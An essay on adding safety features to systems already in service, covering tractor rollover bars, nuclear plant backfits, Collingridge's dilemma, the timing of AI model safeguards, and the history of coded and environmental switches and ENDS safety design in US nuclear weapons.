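# Adding safety mechanisms to systems already in use, from nuclear weapons to AI models

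## What it means to add safety to a system already in use

A retrofit is a part or feature added to a machine, building or other system after its manufacture. Merriam-Webster's *retrofit* entry links the idea to the Second World War, when weapons technology moved so fast that planes and ships were out of date before they were finished. Many later retrofits were meant to improve safety. The United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it had already deployed, farmers bolt rollover bars onto old tractors, and AI companies put filters around models that the public is already using.

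A safety retrofit differs from ordinary design work in that the designers had settled the system's architecture before anyone required the feature, and units were already in service when the requirement came. The existing design usually lacks room for the new part, a place to attach it, or the strength to carry it. Owners depend on the units in service, and some of those units are hard to find or reach. The dictionary's definition includes equipment "not available or considered necessary at the time of manufacture", so the safety device may not have existed yet, or it may have existed but nobody thought it worth having.

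### The choices open to an owner

An old farm tractor is a simple example. Tractors can tip over and crush their drivers. A rollover bar, or a cab with a strong frame, keeps a belted driver inside a protected space. *Tractors and Rollover Protection in the United States* (Murphy, Myers and colleagues, 2010) traces the recognition of overturn deaths back to the 1920s, but American manufacturers didn't make the bar standard on all tractors until 1985. Tractors last a long time, and of the roughly 4.2 million on US farms and ranches, about 1.7 million had no bar, including some from the 1930s.

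Repairing such a tractor with new brakes or a new axle housing restores it to its original specification. That specification didn't include a bar, so the driver is as exposed as before. Adding a bar is a retrofit because it goes beyond the original specification.

Or the owner can leave the machine unchanged and restrict how people use it, by telling drivers to stay off steep slopes, slow down in turns and keep away from ditches. US workplace rules require employers to teach hired drivers these precautions every year. A procedural restriction costs almost nothing, but it works only as well as the driver's judgement. Murphy and colleagues describe tests in which tractor operators' estimates of a slope got worse as the slope got steeper. Novices were about six times as likely as experienced operators to judge the angle accurately, and the experienced operators were also willing to drive on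 slightly steeper ground.

The retrofit is to fit a roll bar to the tractor. Murphy and colleagues put the average cost at $935 with installation; a later paper, *Key factors for successful implementation*, gives about $1,200 for the kit. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that overturn deaths would fall by at least 71% if every American tractor had a bar. But some tractors cannot be fitted with one. Bars often attach to the axle housing, which on many tractors built before 1966 is too weak to withstand an overturn. In New York, about 23% of the farmers who called a hotline for bar kits owned a tractor with a weak rear axle or one for which nobody made a kit. Farmers can also install the bars incorrectly. Engineers who inspected 53 bars that farmers had fitted themselves found potentially life-threatening faults in 9%, nearly all involving the wrong anchoring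 bolts.

Replacement means buying a newer tractor with the bar built in, which protects the driver at least as well as fitting a bar to the old one. *Prevention Effectiveness of Rollover Protective Structures Part III* compared both strategies with doing nothing over 23 years, and put the cost per injury averted at $489,373 for fitting bars and $14.3 million for replacing the tractors. The last option is retirement, in which the owner scraps the tractor and does without it. Safety campaigners have proposed buying up old tractors for this purpose.

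Most owners of tractors without a rollover bar have not added one, probably because a bar costs around a thousand dollars and the risk to any one tractor is small. Murphy and colleagues' figure of 4.5 deaths a year per 100,000 unprotected tractors means about one chance in 22,000 per tractor each year. Across the country, that small risk added up to 381 overturn deaths at work on farms between 2003 and 2007. The National ROPS Rebate Program, which refunds up to 70% of the cost, counts a little over 3,700 bars installed since 2006, or about two for every thousand tractors that lacked one.

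US nuclear regulation makes a legal distinction between repair and retrofit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a change it imposes on a licensed plant a backfit. Under the federal rule, eCFR's *Backfitting*, the change must come from a new or amended requirement, or from a new staff interpretation of an old one. The Commission normally has to show that the added protection justifies the cost. It can skip that analysis when a change only brings the plant back into line with its existing licence, presumably because the operator was already required to comply. "Backfit" is somewhat broader than "retrofit" because it covers new procedures as well as new hardware. For any plant with a construction permit issued after October 21, 1985, it also covers changes imposed after the permit is issued but before the plant has run.

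A government with nuclear weapons faces the tractor owner's choices at higher stakes. A warhead contains radioactive material and high explosive, and it detonates as intended only if an electrical sequence arms it and then fires it. Many of the safety features that engineers later added are switches meant to stop this sequence from completing by accident or without authority. A weapon that never receives its arming signal is much safer than one that does, but Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) warned in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, a review for the House Armed Services Committee, that a fire or crash might still set off the high explosive directly. This would scatter plutonium and could conceivably also produce a nuclear yield.

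The review also contains an example of a procedural restriction. The SRAM-A was a short-range nuclear missile that American bombers carried while on alert, and people had raised concerns about its safety since 1974. In June 1990 the Secretary of Defense took it off the alert bombers. This reduced the time the warhead spent near fuel, engines and runways but did not change the warhead itself. Drell and colleagues thought this insufficient, because the missiles stayed in reserve and would go back onto aircraft in a crisis, under the worst conditions for handling them. They found that most of the stockpile needed modification to meet modern safety criteria unless the government retired it.

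### Why requirements come late

A safety feature that nobody demanded at the start may be worth adding once a system is in service. In *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tells its inspectors that good practice can change because people learn more about a hazard, because they stop accepting a level of risk they used to accept, or because technology improves and controls get cheaper.

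Accidents are the most familiar trigger for retrofits. In a Kentucky trial that Murphy and colleagues describe, researchers promoted rollover bars for tractors in two counties and kept others for comparison. After a driver died in a rollover in one of the comparison counties, a local dealer began retrofitting tractors so energetically that he confounded the results. The danger had been known for decades, but apparently a nearby death moved him to act when the statistics had not.

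Analysis can have the same effect without any accident. Drell and colleagues reported that by 1990, new three-dimensional calculations had shown a greater risk of unintended detonation for some warheads than experts had believed.

The system's use may also move away from what its designers intended. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and an earlier safety researcher, Jens Rasmussen, to argue that systems in operation tend to drift toward higher risk. Pressure to save money weakens the defences, and operators find workable shortcuts around the official procedure. Rasmussen thought this drift was predictable enough to manage. If systems do drift this way, a safeguard that was adequate on delivery can become inadequate without any change to the hardware.

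Public tolerance is harder to isolate because it rarely changes on its own. The SRAM-A had worried people for sixteen years, but the government pulled it from alert only after the concern became public. The new calculations probably contributed to that decision, though much of what had changed was that more people knew about the concern.

Roll bars became standard on tractors six decades after people recognized the danger of fatal overturns, so late discovery doesn't explain the delay very well. For part of that time, manufacturers offered the bar at extra cost, and many buyers turned it down. A safety requirement can come late because the people who would have to pay for it don't want to.

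### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote the best-known account of the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote its central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

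Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or with lead in petrol. Later generations could see the trouble plainly and had built their lives around the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets this out as a formal argument:

- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to consequences as they appear.
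- Prediction fails because early forecasts are unreliable.
- Reaction fails because the developed technology has become rigid.
- So the attempt at control fails either way.

The rigidity has more than one cause. Collingridge emphasised interdependence, where changing one developed technology means changing others that have grown up around it. The *UCLA Law Review* article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on the groups that come to have an interest in the technology's continued use. A tractor owner faces both problems on a small scale when the axle can't carry the bar and the farm can't spare the tractor.

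Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility, so that mistakes can be found quickly and fixed inexpensively. Genus and Stirling list the features he thought worked against this, including long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. Tractors are a modest example of corrigibility. Manufacturers sold rollover bars as an option from 1966 to the late 1970s, so tractors from those years can generally be fitted with one today, even if the first buyer didn't want it. Many older tractors cannot.

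Croy replies that corrigibility costs money, and that a designer who cannot predict the harm cannot tell how much corrigibility to pay for. I find this persuasive up to a point. The tractor makers knew about overturns, so they knew which part had to be strong, whereas an instruction to leave room for an unknown safety feature is much vaguer.

The more serious objection is to the first half of the dilemma, the claim that early prediction fails. That claim depends on new technologies bringing new kinds of harm, and often they don't. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, published in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that many harms travel through flows of energy and material that scientists already understand, such as exhaust gases and industrial waste. An engineer can estimate what a novel engine will emit without knowing how society will come to use it. Croy makes a similar point, that people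 could forecast the consequences of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. The historical record also counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma, because industrial democracies have reduced many environmental and safety risks since the 1970s, usually after a delay.

Nuclear power is an awkward case for Collingridge here, because he regarded it as the strongest example of his dilemma. The article attributes nuclear power's comparatively good safety record to layers of redundant protection and to the small number of sites, run by technically competent organisations. These conditions are also close to ideal for making late changes, and nearly the opposite of those for 1.7 million privately owned tractors.

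The objection refutes the claim that control must fail, but not the weaker claim that late control is usually harder, which the article accepts. It is also less reassuring for some technologies than for others. The article lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest to manage, and a general-purpose AI model seems to fit that description rather well.

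### Two meanings of "late" for an AI model

A language model is a program that produces text. Its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, determine its behaviour. Developers usually train it in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses general data and gives the model most of its knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

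The developer then chooses whether to host the model or release its weights. A hosted model runs on servers the developer controls, and users send requests and receive answers without having access to the weights. Anyone can download, copy and change the weights of an open-weight model.

Critics who say that AI developers add safety late may mean either of two things. A developer may pretrain a model first and teach it to refuse dangerous requests only in post-training, before any customer has used it. Or a developer may release the model, discover a problem, and then add a safeguard such as a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. The first adds safety late in development and the second adds it after release, so only the second meets both conditions for a retrofit. Refusal training before release is closer to a factory bolting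 a bar onto a tractor designed without one, where the addition may fit badly but the product is not yet in use.

Safety mechanisms can be added late in a model's development or after its release. An experiment that moves safety training from post-training into pretraining tests whether the timing of that training matters, but not how well a classifier works when a developer installs it six months after release. Before release, a developer can retrain the model, test it again or postpone the launch. After release, customers have built products on the model's existing behaviour, and people may already be misusing it. The claim that late safety always leaves gaps covers both cases, but evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other.

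Post-training is a technique from the building stage, but it becomes a retrofit when a developer gives a hosted model another round while the public is using it, then swaps the new weights in for the old. Withdrawing the model and offering a newly trained one is replacement, even if users notice only a different version number. New terms of use are a procedural restriction, and shutting the model down is retirement. With open weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and copies already downloaded go on working as before.

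## Switches added to the arming circuits of deployed nuclear weapons

A safety feature added to an existing nuclear weapon needs an access point, a place in the old design where the new part can act. Its effectiveness also depends on the old parts it connects to.

The easiest place to add a safety mechanism is a wire in an electrical circuit. A switch placed in series, meaning in line with the other parts, breaks the circuit and stops the current whenever it is open. A weapon's arming circuit carries the signals that make the weapon ready to fire. To add a switch there, an engineer has to choose the right line, break it and find room for the new part, but doesn't have to change the parts at either end. The switch adds no energy of its own. If it sticks closed, the weapon is about as safe as it was before the retrofit, and if it sticks open, the weapon is a dud. A dud is safe, but a military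 service may need the weapon to work, which probably explains much of the services' dislike of such switches. A series switch also doesn't stop current that arrives by another route, as might happen in a crushed or burning weapon.

Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, describes arming switches in even the earliest American weapons, some worked by hand and others by small motors. As a cruder protection, crews also kept the fissile material in a separate capsule, without which the weapon was only a conventional explosive. From 1957 the United States produced its weapons sealed, with the fissile material already inside. It had also begun to keep loaded bombers on constant ground alert, so the electrical switches now mattered much more.

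Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque, was largely responsible for adding new switches. It engineered the non-nuclear parts of weapons for the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of building them. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history of the effort by a Sandia engineer, describes a review of past accidents by a colleague, Carl Carlson. Carlson concluded that the real opportunities for making weapons safer lay in the electrical systems of the weapon or of the aircraft carrying it.

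Carlson's review led first to changes to the aircraft. He found that the control box in almost every nuclear-armed aircraft made arming a bomb too easy. Sandia designed a better box, but the services at first declined to pay for it. Sandia also proposed a second cockpit switch, in series with the box but some distance from it, so that another crew member would have to confirm the intention to release a bomb. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, fitted the new box in 1958 and the second switch in 1959.

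The Livermore weapons laboratory preferred a mechanical device inside the nuclear part of the weapon. Stevens recounts the failure of the first one, which a physicist had designed in a hurry. Engineers had developed it in ordinary air, but in service it sat in an oxygen-free environment, where friction between its sliding metal surfaces became too great for the spring motor to overcome. The failure led to a costly retrofit and angered the Navy. An electrical switch can also fail, but it doesn't have to move anything inside the nuclear part of the weapon.

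### Sensing a launch

The first big retrofit of a switch into a missile warhead began with the Mk 49, which the United States built for its early Atlas, Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles. The warhead contained no power source. Its designers, including Stevens, regarded it as inert until the missile sent two separate arming signals in flight, and they dropped a safety switch they had planned. In January 1958 Stevens presented the design to an Air Force safety study group. The group's report included a standard warning that a knowledgeable person could deliberately detonate this warhead, like all the others the group had examined, so physical security was the main protection.

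Bob Peurifoy, Stevens's supervisor, didn't want to depend on security alone. He had Stevens fit a pair of motion-sensing switches, of a type Sandia was developing for a bomb, into one of the Mk 49's arming lines. Engineers came to call such a switch an environmental sensing device because it closes only when it senses the conditions of real delivery, such as missile acceleration. Stevens says the switches were meant to guard against mistakes by friendly troops handling a warhead before they installed it. The director of the Livermore laboratory had once seen a technician at a military site testing a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently without permission.

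The Army's design agency objected. Sandia had planned for the switches to close as the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere, but the Army's equipment sensed the same deceleration to arm the warhead. An Army officer argued that the new switches might interfere at the critical moment. With the missile programmes being rushed after Sputnik, Sandia didn't argue and turned the switches round so that they responded to the launch instead. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted that the devices were necessary.

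Most of Stevens's technical account matches Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968). The history comes from the same laboratory, so it is not a fully independent check, but it predates his published version by three decades. Work on the switch began in May 1958, and the first plan was for a device that sensed re-entry. By October the military required one that closed late in the missile's acceleration, the change Stevens describes. Stevens gives August 1959 as the deadline for supplying kits to the Air Force, and Sandia's earlier history dates the first converted warheads to that October. Apart from the switch, the new version of the warhead was identical to the old one.

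The Defense Department also wanted the switch in a spot that was slow and difficult to reach. This was a sensible precaution against tampering, but it presumably also made the retrofit harder, because the engineers installing the switch had to reach the same spot.

### One switch for most of the stockpile

In May 1959 Sandia made Stevens coordinator of a much larger programme to put safety devices into every nuclear warhead bound for Europe. Project teams added the switch to the designs of weapons still in development. For weapons in production, the factory changed the design partway through the run. Weapons already in the stockpile needed retrofit kits, which military crews were to install in Europe.

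Sandia's managers decided to develop a single switch, the MC-1107, for most of these weapons. One design would be cheaper than many, but it had to fit the weapon with the least room, and a failure would have delayed the whole programme. A piston moved through a cylinder and controlled the flow of air past it, so that the switch responded to a change in the missile's velocity and not to the violent but very brief acceleration of a dropped warhead. This worked only if the piston fitted its cylinder closely. Stevens gives the tolerance on the piston's diameter as 20 millionths of an inch, or about half a thousandth of a millimetre, and Sandia doubted that American manufacturers could achieve it.

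When prototypes had problems, Sandia set up a task group from all the organisations involved. Stevens recalls some fingerpointing, since none of them wanted to be blamed for a late or faulty switch. He credits a commercial supplier with saving the project by adapting its process for coating moving parts with metal to reduce friction. He also links the work to the clean room, which his colleague Willis Whitfield invented during this period. Sandia National Laboratories says Whitfield took on the problem of close-tolerance parts in 1959, which is consistent with Stevens's account.

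Stevens was astonished to find that the weapon design teams generally resented the order to include the switch, which they saw as an intrusion on their right to design their own weapons. Some team leaders also disliked having to explain to their military customers why a finished weapon needed a safety correction. People at Sandia had made matters worse by calling the switches "goofproofers", and an Air Force representative told one manager bluntly that the service had no personnel who goofed off. Sandia had standardised the switch but not its access point. When Stevens diagrammed where each team had placed the switches, he found no common approach, sometimes not even within a single team.

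Crawford (2023), writing in a newsletter, gives some outside support for the breadth of the programme, noting that a different warhead, the W25, gained an environmental sensing device in its first modification. The evidence for the resentment comes mainly from Stevens, whom Sandia had sent to get the resentful teams to comply. His account is believable partly because it doesn't flatter his own side, which chose the name "goofproofer".

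Safety kits were not always installed soon after they were designed. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. Sandia had already designed a modification that, in Stevens's judgement, would have improved how the bomb's hardware responded to the accident, but the kit was still in the supply system. The Air Force then took all bombs of that type off deployed status until it had modified them. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking whether the services fitted safety retrofits on time, and the next routine safety review of a weapon could be years away.

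Elliott points out that environmental sensing prevents an accidental detonation only if the weapon is not also launched or released by accident. A missile fired by mistake accelerates exactly like one fired on purpose, so more precise machining cannot remove this limit.

### A coded signal where there is no launch

Soldiers put atomic demolition munitions in position on the ground, so there was no launch or fall for a switch to sense. Carlson's report had suggested a locked cap over a weapon's signal connector wherever an environmental sensor wouldn't work. Sandia used one on a demolition munition, and the Army used the same idea on two missile systems it had already fielded.

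Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that offered another solution. It sat inside the weapon and closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Stevens calls the series a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense"; at this stage nobody needed to keep it secret. It was meant to take the place of the missing launch, as a signal so distinctive that an accident was unlikely to produce it.

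The switch gained a second purpose because of concerns about the custody of American weapons in Europe. In 1960 the United States was placing more nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, including some assigned to aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. In December members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited the sites and returned highly critical of the arrangements for keeping the weapons in American custody. Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos, went with them as scientific adviser. Two Sandia engineers had briefed him on the coded switch earlier that year, and he saw that it could prevent a weapon from being used until someone supplied the code.

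The resulting device became the permissive action link, or PAL, a coded switch that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorization. Elliott stresses that its first purpose was to stop an ally, rather than an enemy, from using an American weapon. Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had suggested a lock sealed inside the warhead slightly earlier, in a 1958 report on accidental and unauthorized detonation.

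Stevens did not work on the early PALs himself, so for this part of his history he relies on documents and on conversations with people who did. He reports that three high-level committees studied the matter during 1961 and early 1962, and that some of the studies recommended no hardware, on the grounds that security measures were sufficient. Guards and procedures were already in place and added no part that could fail in wartime. But the committee members who toured the European sites had objected to these arrangements, so relying on them further would not have answered the complaint. Sandia had called the device a "prescribed" action link, but the name became "permissive" at the military's insistence.

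On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which made it national policy to fit PALs rapidly to all American nuclear weapons supporting NATO. It also directed the laboratories to develop more advanced versions. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work.

The Jupiter missile's Mk 49 warhead was among those that received a coded switch, and the engineers worked quickly. According to Sandia's 1968 history, the request arrived in April 1962, six weeks before the President's memorandum. Sandia released the design on September 25, and two warheads had been converted within four days. Stevens seems to date the first PAL kits for missiles to 1961. He may have meant another missile, or misremembered a date from a programme he wasn't part of.

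Sandia had permission to depart from its normal procedures to meet the schedule. It made the conversion parts from development drawings, let the design group approve components itself, and tested every item of hardware where it could. The final evaluation report appeared in May 1964, about twenty months after the first conversions.

The engineers replaced the pack of inertial switches from an earlier retrofit with a coded switch pack. The first retrofit had in effect created an access point for the second, but space was short. The warhead needed a new pressure cover and gained 12 pounds, and the environmental sensing switches lost the cross-connections between their two channels. The change made the warhead harder to use without permission, but also somewhat less reliable, because the failure of any one of these sensing switches now disabled a whole channel.

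PALs also needed supporting equipment and people. Sandia's engineers went to Europe to help officers devise a system for holding the codes and releasing them on the President's authority. Then the batteries and chargers that powered the equipment began to fail. Two more engineers, Ken Flynn and Gene Ives, worked through the problems with the troops and sent back information for design changes. Stevens says their presence reduced some of the resentment, but that some officers still believed civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them.

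### Why the safety switch and the control switch stayed separate

An environmental sensing device and a PAL are both normally open switches in the arming circuit. Using one switch for both jobs would have saved space and weight, particularly in a warhead as cramped as the Mk 49.

Sandia refused to combine the safety and control switches, mainly because, as Stevens explains, they should close at different times. A safety switch protects against accidents, so it should stay open as long as practical, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target in wartime. A control switch protects against unauthorized use and should close soon after proper authorization arrives, so that the force is ready to act.

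A single switch could not fully protect against both unauthorized use and accidents. If it closed on authorization, the weapon would lose its protection against accidents while crews were still preparing to launch, when people are rushed and accidents are likely. If it closed only after launch, the crew might not learn that a code was wrong until it was too late to correct it. Sandia therefore gave the two functions separate hardware and assigned them to separate research groups.

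Elliott observes that safety and control features often overlap. Environmental sensing serves both purposes, since a thief could use a stolen missile warhead only by launching it in the expected way. The coded switch, now a control feature, started out as a safety device for demolition munitions. Sandia's rule makes most sense as a rule about what each switch can be relied on to do. A PAL may happen to block a stray current, but crews will close it early, and a safety case that relied on it would then fail.

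Operators also resist control switches, because a lost or delayed code can stop a launch. Elliott repeats a well-known story that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not slow a launch, and left them that way until 1977. He also notes that eight zeros don't fit the code length of any PAL type in the published descriptions, so the story may be wrong in its details. The same motive appears in a better-documented dispute over a bomb.

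### The B61-5 on an old aircraft

The B61-5, which reached production in late 1977, was the first weapon to include most of the new features of Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS). One of these was a strong link, a switch built to stay open in an accident and close only on a specific intended signal. The aircraft was supposed to send this signal after take-off.

One of the aircraft assigned to carry the bomb was the F-4, an ageing fighter-bomber that lacked the equipment to send the required signal. The Air Force had anticipated this problem, so its requirements for the bomb included a selector switch on the outside of the casing that could override one of the two safety components. Under the proposed rules, crews would set the switch to override when they loaded the bomb and leave it there throughout ground alert.

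Sandia objected to the override in a letter of December 1977. Three years earlier, in what became known as the Fowler letter, the laboratory had questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft more generally. The override removed the feature that protected the bomb against electrical faults in the aircraft. According to Stevens, F-4s had sent stray voltages into bombs at least five times in the previous four years, and one of these incidents had operated a safety component. Sandia saw no clearly compelling operational need to accept the risk.

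The F-4 could not send the signal in flight, so the argument was about how long the bomb should sit on the ground without its full protection. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. Leon Smith, the Sandia director who took part in a review at an air base in West Germany, similarly thought the crew could wait until the last opportunity before take-off and still meet the required timetable. The Air Force preferred to send the signal at loading, and the review recommended approving the Air Force's rules.

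The inertial switch of 1959 had avoided this problem because every missile accelerates at launch, so the missile needed no new equipment. The B61-5's strong link needed a deliberate signal, which required equipment in both the bomb and the aircraft. Engineers had built the bomb's part into a new design, but the aircraft was old and would have needed a retrofit. Without it, a modern bomb stood on alert with one of its two detonation safety features switched off. The PAL was presumably still locked, but Sandia's principle was not to count that as protection against an accident.

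This account gives little of the Air Force's case, partly because it comes from Stevens, who was on the losing side and doesn't give the service's reasons for wanting the override at loading. Doing it then would have spared crews a task in an emergency, though Smith judged that they had time for it. The dispute also damaged relations between Sandia and the Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons programme. The department seemed offended by Sandia's letter and told the laboratory to send future comments through a regional office, which had already approved interim rules without consulting Sandia. Stevens is certain that the F-4's approaching retirement from the nuclear role helped persuade the laboratory not to take the disagreement any higher.

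## Isolating the detonation circuit against fire and crash

The strong link that the F-4 couldn't operate was part of a larger design that Sandia's engineers developed after the Defense Department tightened its numerical safety requirements for nuclear weapons. A typical requirement of the mid-1960s limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure to one in a million. Its drafters never specified whether the limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. Stevens says this worried Carl Walske, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for nuclear weapons. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the national risk was about one in a hundred, which Walske didn't think anyone in authority could accept.

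Sandia's engineers told him they had meant one in a million per accident. The criteria of 1968, most of them in a letter that Walske sent that March, set these limits:

- In normal environments, meaning the storage, transport and handling that a weapon must survive in working order, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it may not exceed one in a million per accident.
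- If the high explosive detonates from a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT may not exceed one in a million.

If each weapon's risk is one in a billion over its lifetime, the national risk from 10,000 weapons is one in 100,000. The accident limit assumes that an accident has already happened. Weaver reports in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that some agencies had been counting the low probability of a crash as part of a weapon's safety, which improves the figure but doesn't make the weapon any safer in a crash. Drell and colleagues report that the nuclear design itself must meet the one-point limit, without a safety device, so changes to the electrical system can address only the other two limits.

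Walske wrote that he expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. Within four years Sandia had redesigned the electrical safety system.

### Charred circuit boards

Stevens took charge of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia in 1968, and Stan Spray led the group within it assigned to find a better approach. They soon found that nobody could show whether existing weapons met the limits. No accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation, but there had been too few accidents to prove much. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 in the history of the American stockpile. Even if every one had been a fair test, 32 accidents without a detonation would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of an accident causing one is below about one in eleven. Some weren't fair tests, because the weapon's fissile capsule was not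 inside it.

Calculation looked no better. Defense contractors estimated the chance of an unsafe failure at one in ten billion or less, but Stevens saw that no accident data could support such figures. To find out how hard the calculation was, his staff drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches like those in early weapons, and used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to look for ways it could fail unsafely. The first runs suggested far more possible failure paths than anyone could examine.

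The engineers also found that they had misunderstood the materials. According to Donnell, the older assumptions were that soldered joints would open in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would leave the weapon a dud. Between 1969 and 1972, Spray's group and Sandia's materials specialists tested these ideas by heating components, first samples such as the plastic coating on copper wire and then circuit boards sealed in plastic. With every combination of board and sealing plastic, there was some range of temperature and time in which the plastic charred and let current flow between circuits it had kept apart, which made the circuit diagram a poor guide to the damaged board. Weaver adds that switches could close under impact and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact. The safety department filled a "burned board room" with damaged hardware to show to Sandia's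 managers and visiting defence officials.

One of the charred boards came from the W72, a warhead that had just finished development. In the test, engineers passed a very high current through a ground circuit, and char and splattered metal created new connections. Sandia's managers urged the government to stop production and recall the roughly five units the military already had. Engineers then fitted fuses to those units and to the rest of the production run. This retrofit was relatively easy because the military hadn't yet deployed the weapon.

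In 1972 the Army's own safety committee concluded that the equipment connecting the Safeguard antimissile system to its warheads would not prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The project office appealed to Walske, and its briefer showed a slide with a looser limit than the one in Walske's letter. Walske asked whether the Army could support even that limit. Nobody answered until Stevens said that the hardware would behave unpredictably in an accident. Stevens recalls that Walske grimaced when the committee's chairman then said his group used only qualitative standards and didn't recognise the numerical ones.

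A special group spent the following months on the problem. Engineers fixed some of the faults it found, particularly in the launch circuits of the Sprint missile, but judged that they couldn't fix others before the system was due to enter service. The Army handled those with a procedural restriction instead, under which crews would leave the warhead unconnected until the missile was about to go into its silo.

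### The exclusion region and its links

Spray's staff gave up trying to work out everything that might happen inside a burning weapon. According to Stevens, they asked a narrower question: whether the system would behave in a fire as they had predicted. By mid-1969 they had the basic idea of ENDS, the enhanced safety design later used in the B61-5.

An ENDS designer puts a barrier around the parts that a weapon needs in order to detonate. The space inside is called the exclusion region. Weaver describes the barrier as a complete Faraday cage, a conducting shell that keeps out electrical energy. A circuit board outside the region can still char and short, but the stray current cannot reach the parts inside. This is the principle of isolation, which Donnell defines as "the predictable separation of weapon elements from compatible energy".

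The weapon still has to work when the President orders its use, so the barrier needs openings for arming and firing power. Strong links cover these openings. ENDS uses two, and both must close before the weapon can arm. The intent strong link closes when it receives an input from a human operator, and the trajectory strong link closes when it receives a signal showing that the weapon is on a proper flight path.

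Each strong link responds only to its own unique signal, a long pattern of electrical pulses. A fault is very unlikely to produce this pattern, as with the pulse code in Wilkes's switch for demolition munitions. Many older switches closed on a plain 28-volt supply from the aircraft, which a crossed wire could easily deliver. A strong link that receives the wrong pattern locks itself in the safe position. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, specifies that the weapon may not store the intent signal, so a person has to enter it.

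Engineers call this second principle incompatibility and apply it to the type of power as well as the pattern. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives the example of avoiding 440-volt, three-phase power because it is a common commercial supply. Choosing an unusual form of energy also makes isolation easier. Donnell notes that every barrier leaks a little, and the less the leakage resembles what the weapon needs, the more of it a designer can tolerate.

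No barrier survives every fire, so ENDS also needs a weak link. This is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, and engineers design it to fail permanently under less heat than it takes to make the strong links fail. Under the third principle, inoperability, the weapon can no longer detonate by the time isolation might fail.

Wolfgang illustrates the sequence with a transport accident in which a power line falls across the weapon. An ordinary safety switch has already failed, and the weak link is still intact, so only the open strong links keep the current out. Then the vehicle's fuel catches fire. The strong links eventually get so hot that they can no longer be relied on, but by then the weak link has melted, so any current that gets through can't detonate the weapon. Wolfgang compares the strong links to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar in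 the same fire.

### Why failing in order matters more than strength

Sandia also investigated the more obvious approach of making the bomb strong enough to survive. Project CRESCENT, an engineering study that ran from 1968 to 1970, examined a "super-safe" bomb with a hardened case and thermal insulation, intended to keep the high explosive from going off in a crash or fire. Analysis and tests on scale models showed that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and proportionally heavier, which Stevens doubted the Air Force would want. The study's electrical work was more successful and produced an early form of the strong link, a switch that closed only when it received a train of pulses.

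A more basic drawback of strength is that even a tougher barrier fails if it gets hot enough, and burning missile propellant is much hotter than burning jet fuel. Once the barrier fails, engineers again have to guess what a damaged circuit will do. With a weak link, they need to know only that one part fails before another, not how hot the fire will get or how long it will last.

This is also much easier to demonstrate. The melting point of a material is a fixed property that a laboratory can measure on a few samples, but the path of a current through a charred board depends on the details of each fire. Under the official definition of an abnormal environment, the weapon has to be safe after an accident but doesn't have to work, so the designers can let the accident destroy it.

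The prediction that the weak link will fail first depends on the particular parts and where they are placed. A fire at one end of a weapon might heat the strong links well before it reached the weak link. The Department of Defense therefore describes the ideal arrangement as one with the two side by side. The weak link must also survive decades of ordinary handling, or the weapon will be a dud. In an electrical accident without heat, a thermal weak link does nothing, and the strong links provide all the protection.

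ENDS was not designed to stop the high explosive itself from detonating and scattering plutonium. Preventing that requires insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off.

### What independence is worth

Drell and colleagues report that tests and analysis gave confidence that a single strong link would fail less than once in 1,000 accidents, over a very broad range of accidents. The limit for accidents is one in a million, so ENDS has two strong links. If each link fails once in 1,000 accidents and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million accidents. Designers normally add a third safety subsystem for normal environments, where the limit is one in a billion.

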